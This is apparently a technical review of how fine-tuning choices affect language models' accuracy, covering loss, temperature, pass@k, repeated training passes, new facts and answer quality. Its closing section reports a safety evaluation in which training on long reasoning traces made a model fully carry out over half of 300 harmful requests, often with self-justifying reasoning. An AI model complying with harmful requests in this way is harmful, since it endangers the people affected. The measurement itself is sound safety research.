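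A model can grow more confident without giving better answers, though. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%. Instruction-tuned models have often had other training besides SFT, so SFT may not be responsible for all of this. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), the average log-probability of many outputs rose from one epoch to the next during SFT, often while their quality fell.

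### Small errors in long answers

A model writing a long solution can fail because of errors that are too rare to change its average loss much. If each step is correct with probability $p$, and one error ruins the solution, the chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$. The model gets through 1,000 steps without an error 37% of the time when $p = 0.999$ and 61% of the time when $p = 0.9995$. The average NLL of the correct steps differs by only 0.0005 between the two cases.

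In that comparison, the model with the lower loss is also the better one. But the better model can have the higher loss when most tokens are wording that doesn't affect the result. Suppose a solution has 950 of these tokens and 50 critical ones, such as digits and operators, and any error in a critical token makes the result wrong.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Average NLL of the wording tokens | 0.40 | 0.35 |
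| Probability of each critical token | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Average NLL of the whole solution | 0.381 | 0.334 |
| Chance of getting all 50 critical tokens right | 61% | 22% |

Model D predicts the text better because it has learned the writer's style, but it solves far fewer problems. The critical tokens contribute less than half a percent of either model's loss.

The formula $p^t$ assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a very simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors after 15 turns.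 According to the formula, a model with 99% accuracy per turn would keep that chance above 50% for 68 turns.

The models became less reliable as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with versions containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models had the same weakness. Held-out loss cannot detect this effect because it is always calculated with the correct earlier tokens as context.

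Models trained to think before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed more than 100. Longer answers are therefore not always riskier. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of school maths problems when it wrote out its steps, but only 5.2% when fine-tuned to give the answer directly.

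In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi and Block (2025) show theoretically that when no available model can match the data exactly, training on next-token losses may produce a model worse than the best available one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to answer length. They also prove that the data contain enough information to avoid this, so the problem comes from the kind of training objective.

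### Sampling temperature

Held-out loss uses the model's own probabilities, which correspond to a sampling temperature of 1. Accuracy depends on the temperature the tester chooses. Suppose a solution has 1,000 steps, each with one correct token at probability 0.999 and one wrong token at probability 0.001. At temperature 1, 37% of solutions contain no error, compared with 95% at 0.7 and less than 1% at 1.3. The held-out loss is the same in all three cases because the model and the correct answers have not changed.

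Lowering the temperature helps when the correct token is the model's first choice, but makes the mistake more certain when it isn't. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured both effects for four models on coding, maths and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. At temperature 0, a model either solves a question every time or never does. For questions the model solved at temperature 0, success generally fell as the temperature rose. For the others, success rose from zero to a single peak and then fell.

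Testing two checkpoints at one temperature can make the more confident one look better, as in the comparison of minus p with NLL. The difference in confidence can also make their held-out losses differ. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) reports that the best temperature varies considerably between models, depending on their training.

Some overfitting does more than change a model's temperature. Hyperfitting means fine-tuning a model on a small dataset until it predicts the training text almost perfectly. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024), hyperfitting raised the small model TinyLlama's human preference score on longer passages from 4.9% to 34.4%, about level with Llama 3.1 70B, even though its perplexity on other text became extremely poor. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) shows that hyperfitting changes the order in which a model ranks tokens,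 which no temperature setting can do. These studies measured the quality of open-ended writing, so they don't show that hyperfitting would help with maths.

### One attempt or many

The ranking of two models by accuracy can depend on how many attempts they get at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it solves it at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. A specialist that solves half the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest has an expected accuracy of 45% on one attempt, higher than the 30% of a generalist that solves every problem with probability 0.3. With ten attempts, the generalist is ahead, at about 97% to the specialist's 50%.

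| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 45% | 30% |
| Pass@2 | 49.5% | 51% |
| Pass@16 | 50% | 99.7% |

The generalist is already ahead with two attempts. This matters when a program can check the answers, as with software tests or formal proofs, because a user can then sample many attempts and keep one that works.

Held-out loss can agree with the many-attempt ranking here. Suppose each problem has a one-token answer, and the specialist assigns a probability of 0.0001 to the right answers it never finds. Its NLL is then 4.66, compared with 1.20 for the generalist. A rising held-out loss can therefore be a sign that the model is becoming less able to solve some problems, even while its pass@1 improves, but it isn't a reliable sign. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, trained models on a graph puzzle and found that lower loss could go with worse results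 over many attempts. NLL includes differences in probability that are too small to affect results over any realistic number of attempts. Lowering an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion adds 13.8 to its loss, but a model with 16 attempts would almost certainly miss it either way.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs on school maths problems. Its accuracy on a single attempt improved almost steadily, even though its test loss soon showed overfitting. But the share of problems it solved in 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then declined. The researchers attributed this decline to overconfidence, which led the model to generate too few different solutions. When they needed varied samples, they used models trained for only two epochs.

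### Limiting confidence in maths fine-tuning

Chen, Raventós and colleagues studied this conflict in more detail in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025). They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B with NLL on 12,000 competition-style problems from MATH and tested it on 500 others. The model learned to give the final answer without any working.

| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4k |
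|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

As training went on, the model gave higher probabilities to its greedy answers, but by the end only a small share of its most confident answers were right. Early in the first epoch, training on problems of every difficulty improved pass@256, but near the end of that epoch, further training on the easiest problems lowered it.

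Some of the fall in pass@4k may reflect fewer lucky guesses. Many answers in MATH are small whole numbers, so thousands of short answers drawn from a model can include the correct one even if the model can't solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on written solutions instead, the trade-off was much smaller. Between epochs 3 and 5, pass@1 rose from 9.0% to 9.9%, while pass@64 fell from 61.7% to 60.9%, which is within the margin of error.

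Their remedy is a loss that directly rewards finding the answer at least once in $N$ attempts:

$$-\log\big(1-(1-p)^N\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the complete answer. With $N = 1$, this is ordinary NLL. With larger $N$, it multiplies the NLL gradient by a factor that falls as $p$ rises. For $N = 256$, the factor is 0.88 when $p$ is 0.001, 0.21 when $p$ is 0.01 and almost zero when $p$ is 0.05. Once 256 attempts would probably find an answer, the model stops learning from that example. DFT does the reverse, since its factor grows with the token's probability.

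The new loss improves performance over many attempts but lowers it on a single attempt. After five epochs of training on written solutions, a version with $N = 64$ raised pass@64 from 60.9% to 64.3% but lowered pass@1 from 9.9% to 7.8%. No value of $N$ was best for every number of attempts.

In formal theorem proving, Chen and colleagues applied the limit to each step of a proof. With about 4,000 attempts per theorem, the best setting proved 39.5% of the theorems in the MiniF2F benchmark, compared with 37.4% for NLL. Pooling attempts from five models trained with different limits raised the figure to 43.6%, while the NLL model reached 39.5% with the same total number of attempts. Much of the benefit therefore came from combining models that search in different ways.

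### Avoiding the trade-off

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, connect the loss of variety to the growing weights that Soudry and colleagues described. In a small linear classifier, they found that as the weights grew, the chance of getting each test example right moved towards either 0 or 1. Pass@1 rose and pass@k fell. Gemma-2-2B showed a similar split on school maths problems. If $\rho$ is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, they prove that

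$$\text{average pass@}k \le 1-\Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\rho)\Big)^{k/2}.$$

A larger variance between problems lowers this ceiling. The formula is exact for two attempts, but for more attempts it can give a ceiling far above the true pass@k. For the specialist in the table above, the ceiling on pass@16 is 99.6%, while the true figure is 50%. The variance therefore helps explain why pass@k falls but does not determine by how much.

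Raising the temperature restores some variety, but Dang and colleagues found that it also lowered average accuracy. They got better results by averaging the parameters of a late checkpoint with those of one taken after one epoch, which still produced varied solutions. The averaged model beat the late checkpoint on both pass@1 and pass@k, so fitting the examples for longer does not have to cause the trade-off. The trade-off was also weaker in a larger experiment that trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 worked solutions to maths, science and coding questions. Pass@16 and pass@32 on AIME problems kept rising, but more slowly than before.

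Other kinds of training don't always reduce variety either. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that when reinforcement learning raised pass@1, it generally raised pass@5 and pass@10 too. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Google's PaLM 2-L improved at every number of attempts after training on its own correct solutions, usually most on a single attempt. Both methods train the model on answers it produced itself, so they push it less toward someone else's wording. Variety also matters for further training, because pass@k is a strong indicator of how well a model will do after later reinforcement learning.

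## Training many times on the same examples

In many of the runs where held-out loss rose while answers improved, the model saw the same examples many times. But extra passes also mean extra training, so those runs can't show whether repetition itself helped. Kopiczko and colleagues separated the two by fixing the number of updates. One run made 51,200 updates on 51,200 different examples, and another made the same number on 400 examples, each seen 128 times. The run with repeated examples produced a much more accurate model. Accuracy rose with training fit until the models had nearly memorised their examples, after which fit no longer predicted accuracy.

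### The same number of updates, spent differently

Kopiczko and colleagues used the base versions of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The training answers were long chains of thought from Olmo's SFT data, each at most 10,000 tokens. The training sets ranged from 200 to 51,200 examples, with each set containing all the smaller ones, and the researchers made between 1 and 256 passes over them. The batch size was 1, so the number of updates equalled the number of examples times the number of passes. Each combination of set size and number of passes was a separate run from the base model with its own learning-rate schedule. They chose each model's peak learning rate by testing single passes over the full set, so any bias from this choice should have favoured single-pass training.

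They measured fit as token accuracy on a fixed sample of 200 training examples. Accuracy in the table is the average over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, and training lasted 51,200 updates in every row.

| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B token accuracy | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Qwen3-8B token accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-4B token accuracy | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 76.6% | 15.0% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
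| 2 | 25,600 | 78.8% | 22.6% | 79.4% | 18.9% | 81.5% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% | 84.2% | 25.4% | 88.5% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 91.6% | 33.4% | 96.1% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 99.9% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% | 100.0% | 36.2% | 100.0% | 22.9% |
| 64 | 800 | 100.0% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 34.4% | 100.0% | 18.7% |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0% | 38.4% | 100.0% | 30.4% | 100.0% | 12.4% |

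Between 1 and 32 passes over the same examples, Olmo3-7B's accuracy more than doubled and its average pass@k rose from 40.1% to 73.7%, but its held-out loss also rose substantially. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) likewise reports that test perplexity rose without a matching fall in accuracy.

Each figure in the table comes from one run, and the AIME sets are small, so a difference of a point or two means little. But a 21-point gap, with the same early trend in all three models, is very unlikely to be noise.

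### After full memorisation

Token accuracy can't rank models that have all reached 100%. Three versions of Qwen3-4B had 100.0% token accuracy on the training set, but their benchmark accuracy ranged from 12.4% to 22.9%. The version with the highest benchmark accuracy, 29.1%, predicted only 96.1% of the training tokens correctly. Training loss probably wouldn't have helped either, because it can keep falling after every top prediction is correct. It would tend to be lowest for the version trained for the most passes, which had the lowest benchmark accuracy of the three.

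Token accuracy works better as a signal to stop training. For each model, the first run above 96% either scored best or came within half a point of the best. That threshold is easy to choose after seeing the results, though. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping at full memorisation, which would have lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 3 to 6 points.

It isn't clear that too many passes caused the decline, because the 128-pass run also had only 400 distinct examples. To help separate the two, Kopiczko and colleagues also trained Olmo3-7B on maths solutions written by Qwen3-8B. With 1,600 examples, going from 4 to 16 passes raised average accuracy from 22.1% to 35.5%. With 16 passes, going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised it from 26.1% to 35.5%. Both changes increased the number of updates from 6,400 to 25,600. So new examples still helped when the model saw each one often enough. With solutions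 from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase in examples raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 20.8%.

### Learning to finish an answer

After one pass over the training data, Olmo3-7B scored 11.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The score was this low because most of its answers were unfinished when Kopiczko and colleagues cut them off at 30,000 tokens, three times the length of the longest training example. Across the three benchmarks, 24% of answers finished within that limit after one pass, compared with 89% after 32.

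For GPQA, they also counted how many of the finished answers were correct. The overall scores in this evaluation are a little higher than in their main results, but the trend is the same.

| Passes | Answers finished | Correct, all answers | Correct, finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Accuracy among finished answers hardly changed, so the whole gain on this test came from finishing more often. The reasoning may still have improved. The single-pass model probably finished the easier questions, and 41% on nearly all the questions is a better result than 43% on an easy third. Guessing can't account for the gain, because the 16-pass model finished 537 more answers and got 212 more right, or 39% of the difference.

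It is surprising that repetition teaches a model to stop, because every example ends with the same marker and each run processed 51,200 examples, so all the models saw the marker equally often. One possible explanation is that the marker always follows a complete solution in training, whereas a model writing its own answer must first reach a conclusion. A model that wanders or repeats itself may never write the kind of text that the marker follows. Sharper predictions could help it avoid this, and Kopiczko and colleagues found that the average entropy of the predictions fell with more passes. However, they say that they found no definite cause.

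### Learning from wrong solutions

They favour the interpretation that repetition brings out skills the base model already has. The best evidence comes from training on mistakes. They divided Qwen3-8B's maths solutions by whether the final answer was correct and trained Olmo3-7B on each group separately, with 6,400 updates in each run.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
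| Correct solutions, 1 pass | 13.3% | 15.0% | 3.0% |
| Wrong solutions, 1 pass | 15.0% | 13.3% | 4.5% |
| Correct solutions, 16 passes | 37.3% | 34.2% | 23.4% |
| Wrong solutions, 16 passes | 40.0% | 33.3% | 29.3% |

Repetition helped about equally in both groups, even though fitting the wrong solutions more closely meant giving more probability to wrong final answers. This isn't a clean test of whether correctness matters, because the wrong solutions probably came from harder problems, which may be more useful to learn from, and a long solution can contain a lot of sound work before it goes wrong. Still, the model almost certainly didn't learn to solve new problems by memorising the answers to these ones. It more likely learned how to work through a problem and stop. It is still unclear why 400 solutions repeated 16 times would teach that better than 6,400 solutions seen once.

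### A dip and a recovery

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied repetition within a single run. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight passes over about 20,000 maths problems. Qwen3-32B had written long solutions to these problems, all with correct final answers. They tested the model on maths, science (GPQA), coding (LiveCodeBench) and following explicit instructions (IFEval), and averaged the scores over three runs with different random seeds.

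| Passes | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Coding | Instructions | Average GPQA answer, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7% | 41.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 24.3% | 29.3% | 15.5% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 0.5 | 39.1% | 40.3% | 38.6% | 45.4% | 19,200 |
| 1 | 48.3% | 46.1% | 42.0% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 2 | 55.3% | 51.7% | 48.2% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 8 | 66.0% | 63.4% | 54.5% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

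Accuracy outside maths fell steeply and then rose above its starting level. Testing only an early checkpoint would have suggested that maths training harms accuracy on other tasks. The lowest scores came a quarter of the way through the first pass, before the model had seen any example twice, so repetition didn't cause the drop. Science and coding scores had recovered by the end of that pass, but instruction-following took until the fourth.

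Answers were longest when scores were lowest, and many of them probably reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Ren and colleagues also counted phrases such as "wait" and "try again". The model seems to have started reconsidering its answers before it could do so usefully. Halfway through the first pass, wrong GPQA answers contained about 26 of these phrases per 1,000 tokens, compared with about 15 in correct answers. By the end, both were close to 10.

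Granite-4.1-8B showed an even deeper dip in science, from 31.6% to 9.6%, before it reached 50.2%. Gemma3-27B improved less regularly.

At a low learning rate, a short run can end while scores are still in the dip. When Ren and colleagues reduced the rate from 5e-5 to 1e-5, one pass left Qwen3-14B's coding score at 34.4% and its instruction score at 40.5%, both below the base model's. But *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, cites work in which lower rates gave a better balance between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy. The best rate may well depend on the length of training.

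### Eight passes or one

Ren and colleagues then compared repetition with fresh data, again using Qwen3-14B-Base. The first three rows of the table involve the same amount of training text.

| Examples | Passes | Batch size | Updates | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Coding | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 256 | 80 | 44.3% | 44.6% | 42.2% | 54.3% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 640 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 45.4% | 59.8% |
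| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 640 | 61.7% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 640 | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |

Smaller batches gave eight times as many updates in a single pass, which added 2 to 6 points. Replacing that pass with eight passes over an eighth of the data added another 13 or 14 points in maths and science, and less in coding and instruction-following, so more updates alone explain little of the advantage in maths and science. The single pass did slightly better on one test, in which the model has to spot made-up statements (75.2% against 72.6%).

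The last row scores 3 to 6 points higher than the third with the same number of passes and updates. It uses more distinct examples but also processes eight times as much text, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from variety.

### Schedules that do harm

To find out when repetition hurts performance, Ren and colleagues trained the same model for 16 passes under three learning-rate schedules. Each cell shows the score after 4 passes and after 16.

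| Learning rate | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Coding | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5e-5, decaying | 58.7% → 68.7% | 57.7% → 63.3% | 53.0% → 58.0% | 65.5% → 65.6% |
| 5e-5, constant | 62.7% → 64.7% | 56.7% → 62.3% | 54.6% → 54.7% | 65.5% → 60.9% |
| 1e-4, constant | 56.7% → 37.0% | 58.1% → 49.7% | 51.3% → 30.9% | 63.9% → 49.5% |

Training for 16 passes over the same examples did no clear harm when the learning rate decayed. Holding the rate constant at 5e-5 mainly hurt instruction-following. Doubling that constant rate lowered every score in the table, including maths, the subject of the training data.

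Ren and colleagues describe this last result as overfitting, but it could also be instability. The average coding answer was 14,000 tokens long after 10 passes, 26,300 after 12, 13,100 after 14 and 23,300 after 16. Steady memorisation wouldn't obviously produce such swings. Unfinished answers don't explain all of the drop in accuracy either. Coding answers were shorter after 14 passes than after 4, but accuracy was 34.8% instead of 51.3%.

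Both 5e-5 runs appear to have almost no dip in coding. However, they raised the learning rate half as fast at the start as the eight-pass run did, so the lowest point may have fallen between the checkpoints at steps 20 and 40 and been missed.

### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that several passes over a small set of long chains of thought beat one pass over a large set, given the same number of updates. They also found that undertrained models write far too much, and that more distinct examples can still help once there are enough passes. The survey lists another study that found multi-epoch training important.

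The two studies differ on how much repetition helps. On GPQA, eight passes beat one by 13 points in Ren and colleagues' experiment, but by 18 for Olmo3-7B and 20 for Qwen3-8B in Kopiczko and colleagues'. Kopiczko and colleagues' single-pass models finished so few answers that something else in the training recipe, such as the batch size of 1, may have put them at a disadvantage. This is only a suspicion, because the two studies also used different base models and training data.

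The larger uncertainty is how much of the benefit comes from finishing more answers within the token limit. This can't explain why Ren and colleagues' final model beat its base model by 22 points on GPQA, because the base model's answers averaged only 1,000 tokens, so nearly all of them must have finished. But it could explain much of the difference between one pass and eight. After one pass, GPQA answers averaged 17,000 tokens. If the finished ones averaged 9,000, like the final model's, then about a third of the answers hit the limit, and accuracy among the rest was about 70%, higher than the final model's 63%. If the finished ones averaged 13,000, a fifth hit the limit and accuracy among the rest was about 58%. Comparing the one-pass and eight-pass models only on questions both finish would give a better estimate.

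### Forgetting and later training

Kopiczko and colleagues tested whether memorising a few hundred examples damages a model's general knowledge, which they measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They compared many passes over 200 examples with single passes over larger sets, using the same number of updates. Both lowered Olmo3-7B's score, but repetition lowered it less. The researchers scored MMLU from the probabilities that the model gave to the options, so unfinished answers couldn't distort this result. The test covers stored knowledge and is weak evidence about other abilities, such as following instructions.

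Repetition can have a drawback that appears only when someone trains the model again. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base with LoRA on its own correct maths solutions. One version was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each, with the same number of updates. The repeated version's loss on its training texts was 0.277, compared with 0.453 for the base model. Both versions solved about 95% of new problems, as the base model already did, so the closer fit brought no real gain in accuracy.

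Sheikh then trained both versions on 8,544 everyday instructions. The single-pass version still solved 94.8% of the problems, but the repeated version's score fell to 86.0%. In a harsher test, with fewer updates at three times the learning rate, the repeated version's score fell to 59.3%, while the single-pass version's didn't change.

A third version was trained on the same 579 problems as often as the repeated one, but with a new correct solution each time. Neither test harmed it, so the damage came from repeating the same texts and not from having few problems. Sharpening alone didn't seem to cause the damage either. A version trained without repetition on lower-temperature samples became about three-quarters as sharp, and the harsher test didn't harm it. Five updates on new maths solutions recovered most of the repeated version's lost accuracy, bringing it almost level with the single-pass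 one.

Sheikh also tested a skill the base model lacked, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens. The base model solved 0.2% of these problems. After the same number of updates, the model trained in a single pass solved 66.3% and the model trained on repeated examples solved 37.9%. This is one artificial task, but it supports the idea that repetition is better at bringing out an existing skill than at teaching a new one.

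## When a closer fit lowers accuracy

Sheikh tested multiplication, a skill in which practice on one problem can help with the next. Learning where one town is, however, gives a model almost no help in locating another, so if the base model lacks a fact, fitting the training answer is close to pure memorisation. This can also damage the model's recall of facts it already had. Poor training answers and high learning rates can do similar harm.

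### Facts missing from the base model

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues sorted facts by how reliably a base model could already produce them. They tested PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They wrote ten prompts for each question, each with different worked examples, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled at a temperature of 0.5 from each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong.

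They then fine-tuned the model on one category at a time, with training sets of equal size. The test questions covered all four categories and asked about facts that were not in the training data. The best checkpoint usually came after 5 to 10 epochs. After 50 epochs, the model answered every training question correctly.

| Training facts | Base model's answers | Share of all questions | Test accuracy, best checkpoint | Test accuracy, 50 epochs |
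|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always right | 24% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer sometimes right | 23% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers ever right | 17% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model trained on unknown facts lost almost 12 points of accuracy between its best checkpoint and a perfect fit. Most of the loss came from facts that the base model had known well. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on highly known test questions and rose slightly, from 0.6% to 3.2%, on unknown ones.

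Training on "maybe known" facts, which the model could recall only some of the time, gave a higher score than training on highly known facts, the easiest examples. This was mainly because the model got better at other "maybe known" facts.

When Gekhman and colleagues mixed known and unknown facts in equal parts, the model fitted the known ones much faster. Test accuracy was 43.0% at the best checkpoint, when the model had fitted most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. It fell to 38.8% by the time the model had fitted everything. A linear regression over the checkpoints of all the mixtures gave

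$$\text{test accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the known and unknown training examples that the model answers correctly at that checkpoint. By this formula, fitting more examples raises test accuracy only if known facts make up more than about 53% of the newly fitted ones. Early in training they do, so training accuracy and test accuracy rise together. Later, nearly all the newly fitted examples are unknown facts, and the two move in opposite directions. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation but isn't exact. For the half-and-half mixture it can't predict more than about 40.5%, which is below the 43.0% that the model reached.

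Gekhman and colleagues tested whether unknown facts cause the harm by removing them and training for just as long. The regression alone can't show this, because the model fits unknown facts late, when any other damage from long training would also appear. At the best checkpoint, removing them made almost no difference, since the model had fitted few of them by then. After 50 epochs, the models trained without unknown facts had lost very little accuracy, much less than the models trained with them. This is strong evidence that the unknown facts caused most of the loss, rather than the length of training.

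The harm also spread to seven kinds of question that the training data did not contain. Gekhman and colleagues think that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. Another possibility is that the model gives newly learned answers to unrelated questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that these answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Counting how many of the wrong answers appear in the training set could help to separate the two explanations, because a general habit would produce a wider range of plausible guesses.

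Changing the unknown answers to "I don't know" stopped the decline in accuracy on the questions that the model attempted. With the half-and-half mixture, the relabelled model attempted 58.7% of the test questions at its best checkpoint and 55.6% after 50 epochs, and got 61.8% of them right both times. At the best checkpoint, it therefore answered about 36% of all the questions correctly and 22% incorrectly. The ordinary model answered 43% correctly and 57% incorrectly, so which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

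These experiments used a single model and very short answers. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with a newer model and more arbitrary facts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give the codes for terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what genes do (the code for "mitochondrion" is GO:0005739). They trained on 400 terms for 20 epochs and tested on 400 others after each epoch.

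Of the 379 untrained terms it got wrong at the start, the model got only 22 (5.8%) right at any checkpoint. For most of these, the original model had produced the right code at least once in 50 samples. The model also knew 43 codes before training, some in the training set and some not, and it got 24 of them wrong at some point during training. Terms in the training set were about 90% less likely to go wrong at any given time. Both counts include temporary changes, so they don't show how many codes the final model had gained or lost.

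Prior support also affected how fast the model learned the training examples. In a separate run on 800 terms for human symptoms and abnormalities, the model learned 71.9% of the codes within 20 epochs. Codes that had appeared in its earlier samples took 2.9 epochs on average, and the others took 11.4.

A code number gives the model nothing to generalise from, but a gene symbol often resembles the name of the protein. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on gene symbols improved the model's results on some untrained pairs but worsened them on others it already had right.

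Near-perfect training accuracy can overstate what a model has learned, because a memorised fact can still be hard for the model to use. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services to train five commercial models on recent news and facts about invented people. After 30 epochs, the OpenAI models repeated the trained answers almost perfectly, while Google's models struggled to memorise them. The five models averaged 37% accuracy on reworded or derived questions about the new facts. A model that had learned two people's weights was no better than before at saying which of them was heavier. All the models also did badly on questions that moved a news event to a future year, which they should have declined to answer.

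### The quality of the answers

Unknown facts are at least true. Bad answers can do harm even in a subject that the base model handles well, as the corrupted OpenBookQA labels did. Ren and colleagues compared four sets of about 20,000 answers, using the same base models and eight passes over each set. Three of the sets answered the same maths questions:

- **Long traces:** the verified Qwen3-32B solutions from the repetition experiments.
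- **Short solutions:** the same solutions with the exploratory reasoning cut out, leaving the final step-by-step write-up.
- **NuminaMath:** short solutions written by people, some of which skip steps.

The fourth set contained long traces for Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B-Base. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test.

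| Training answers | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Coding | MMLU-Pro | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| NuminaMath | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| Short solutions | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
| Long traces | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| Countdown traces | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 65.4% | 61.3% |

Training on NuminaMath lowered every score, including those in maths. The scores dipped early and recovered little or not at all with more training. Training on the short solutions to the same questions raised every score, so the questions did not cause the drop.

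Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the base model, so its style may be easier for that model to learn than human writing. But InternLM2.5-20B, from a different family, showed the same pattern on MATH500. Its score fell from 53.7% to 45.7% with NuminaMath and rose to 57.9% with the short solutions. Similar style within the Qwen family therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The earlier comparisons of minus p and NLL in maths also used NuminaMath solutions. Repeating them on the verified short solutions would show how much of minus p's lead comes from learning less from poor answers.

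The Countdown result suggests that the form of an answer can matter more than its subject. Traces from this simple number game raised AIME accuracy by 27 points, while maths solutions without exploratory reasoning raised it by about 2. But InternLM2.5-20B gained less than a point on either maths test from the same traces.

### Safety after maths training

The long traces that most improved reasoning also made the model more likely to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave each model 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 grade the final answers. They counted an attack as successful if the answer fully carried out the request.

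| Qwen3-14B-Base | Successful attacks | Answers with self-justifying reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Short solutions | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Long traces | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The increase from 20.0% to 23.3% is only ten requests and could be due to chance, but the increase to 53.7% is far too large to be. Since both sets contained the same questions and final solutions, the exploratory reasoning must account for most of the difference.

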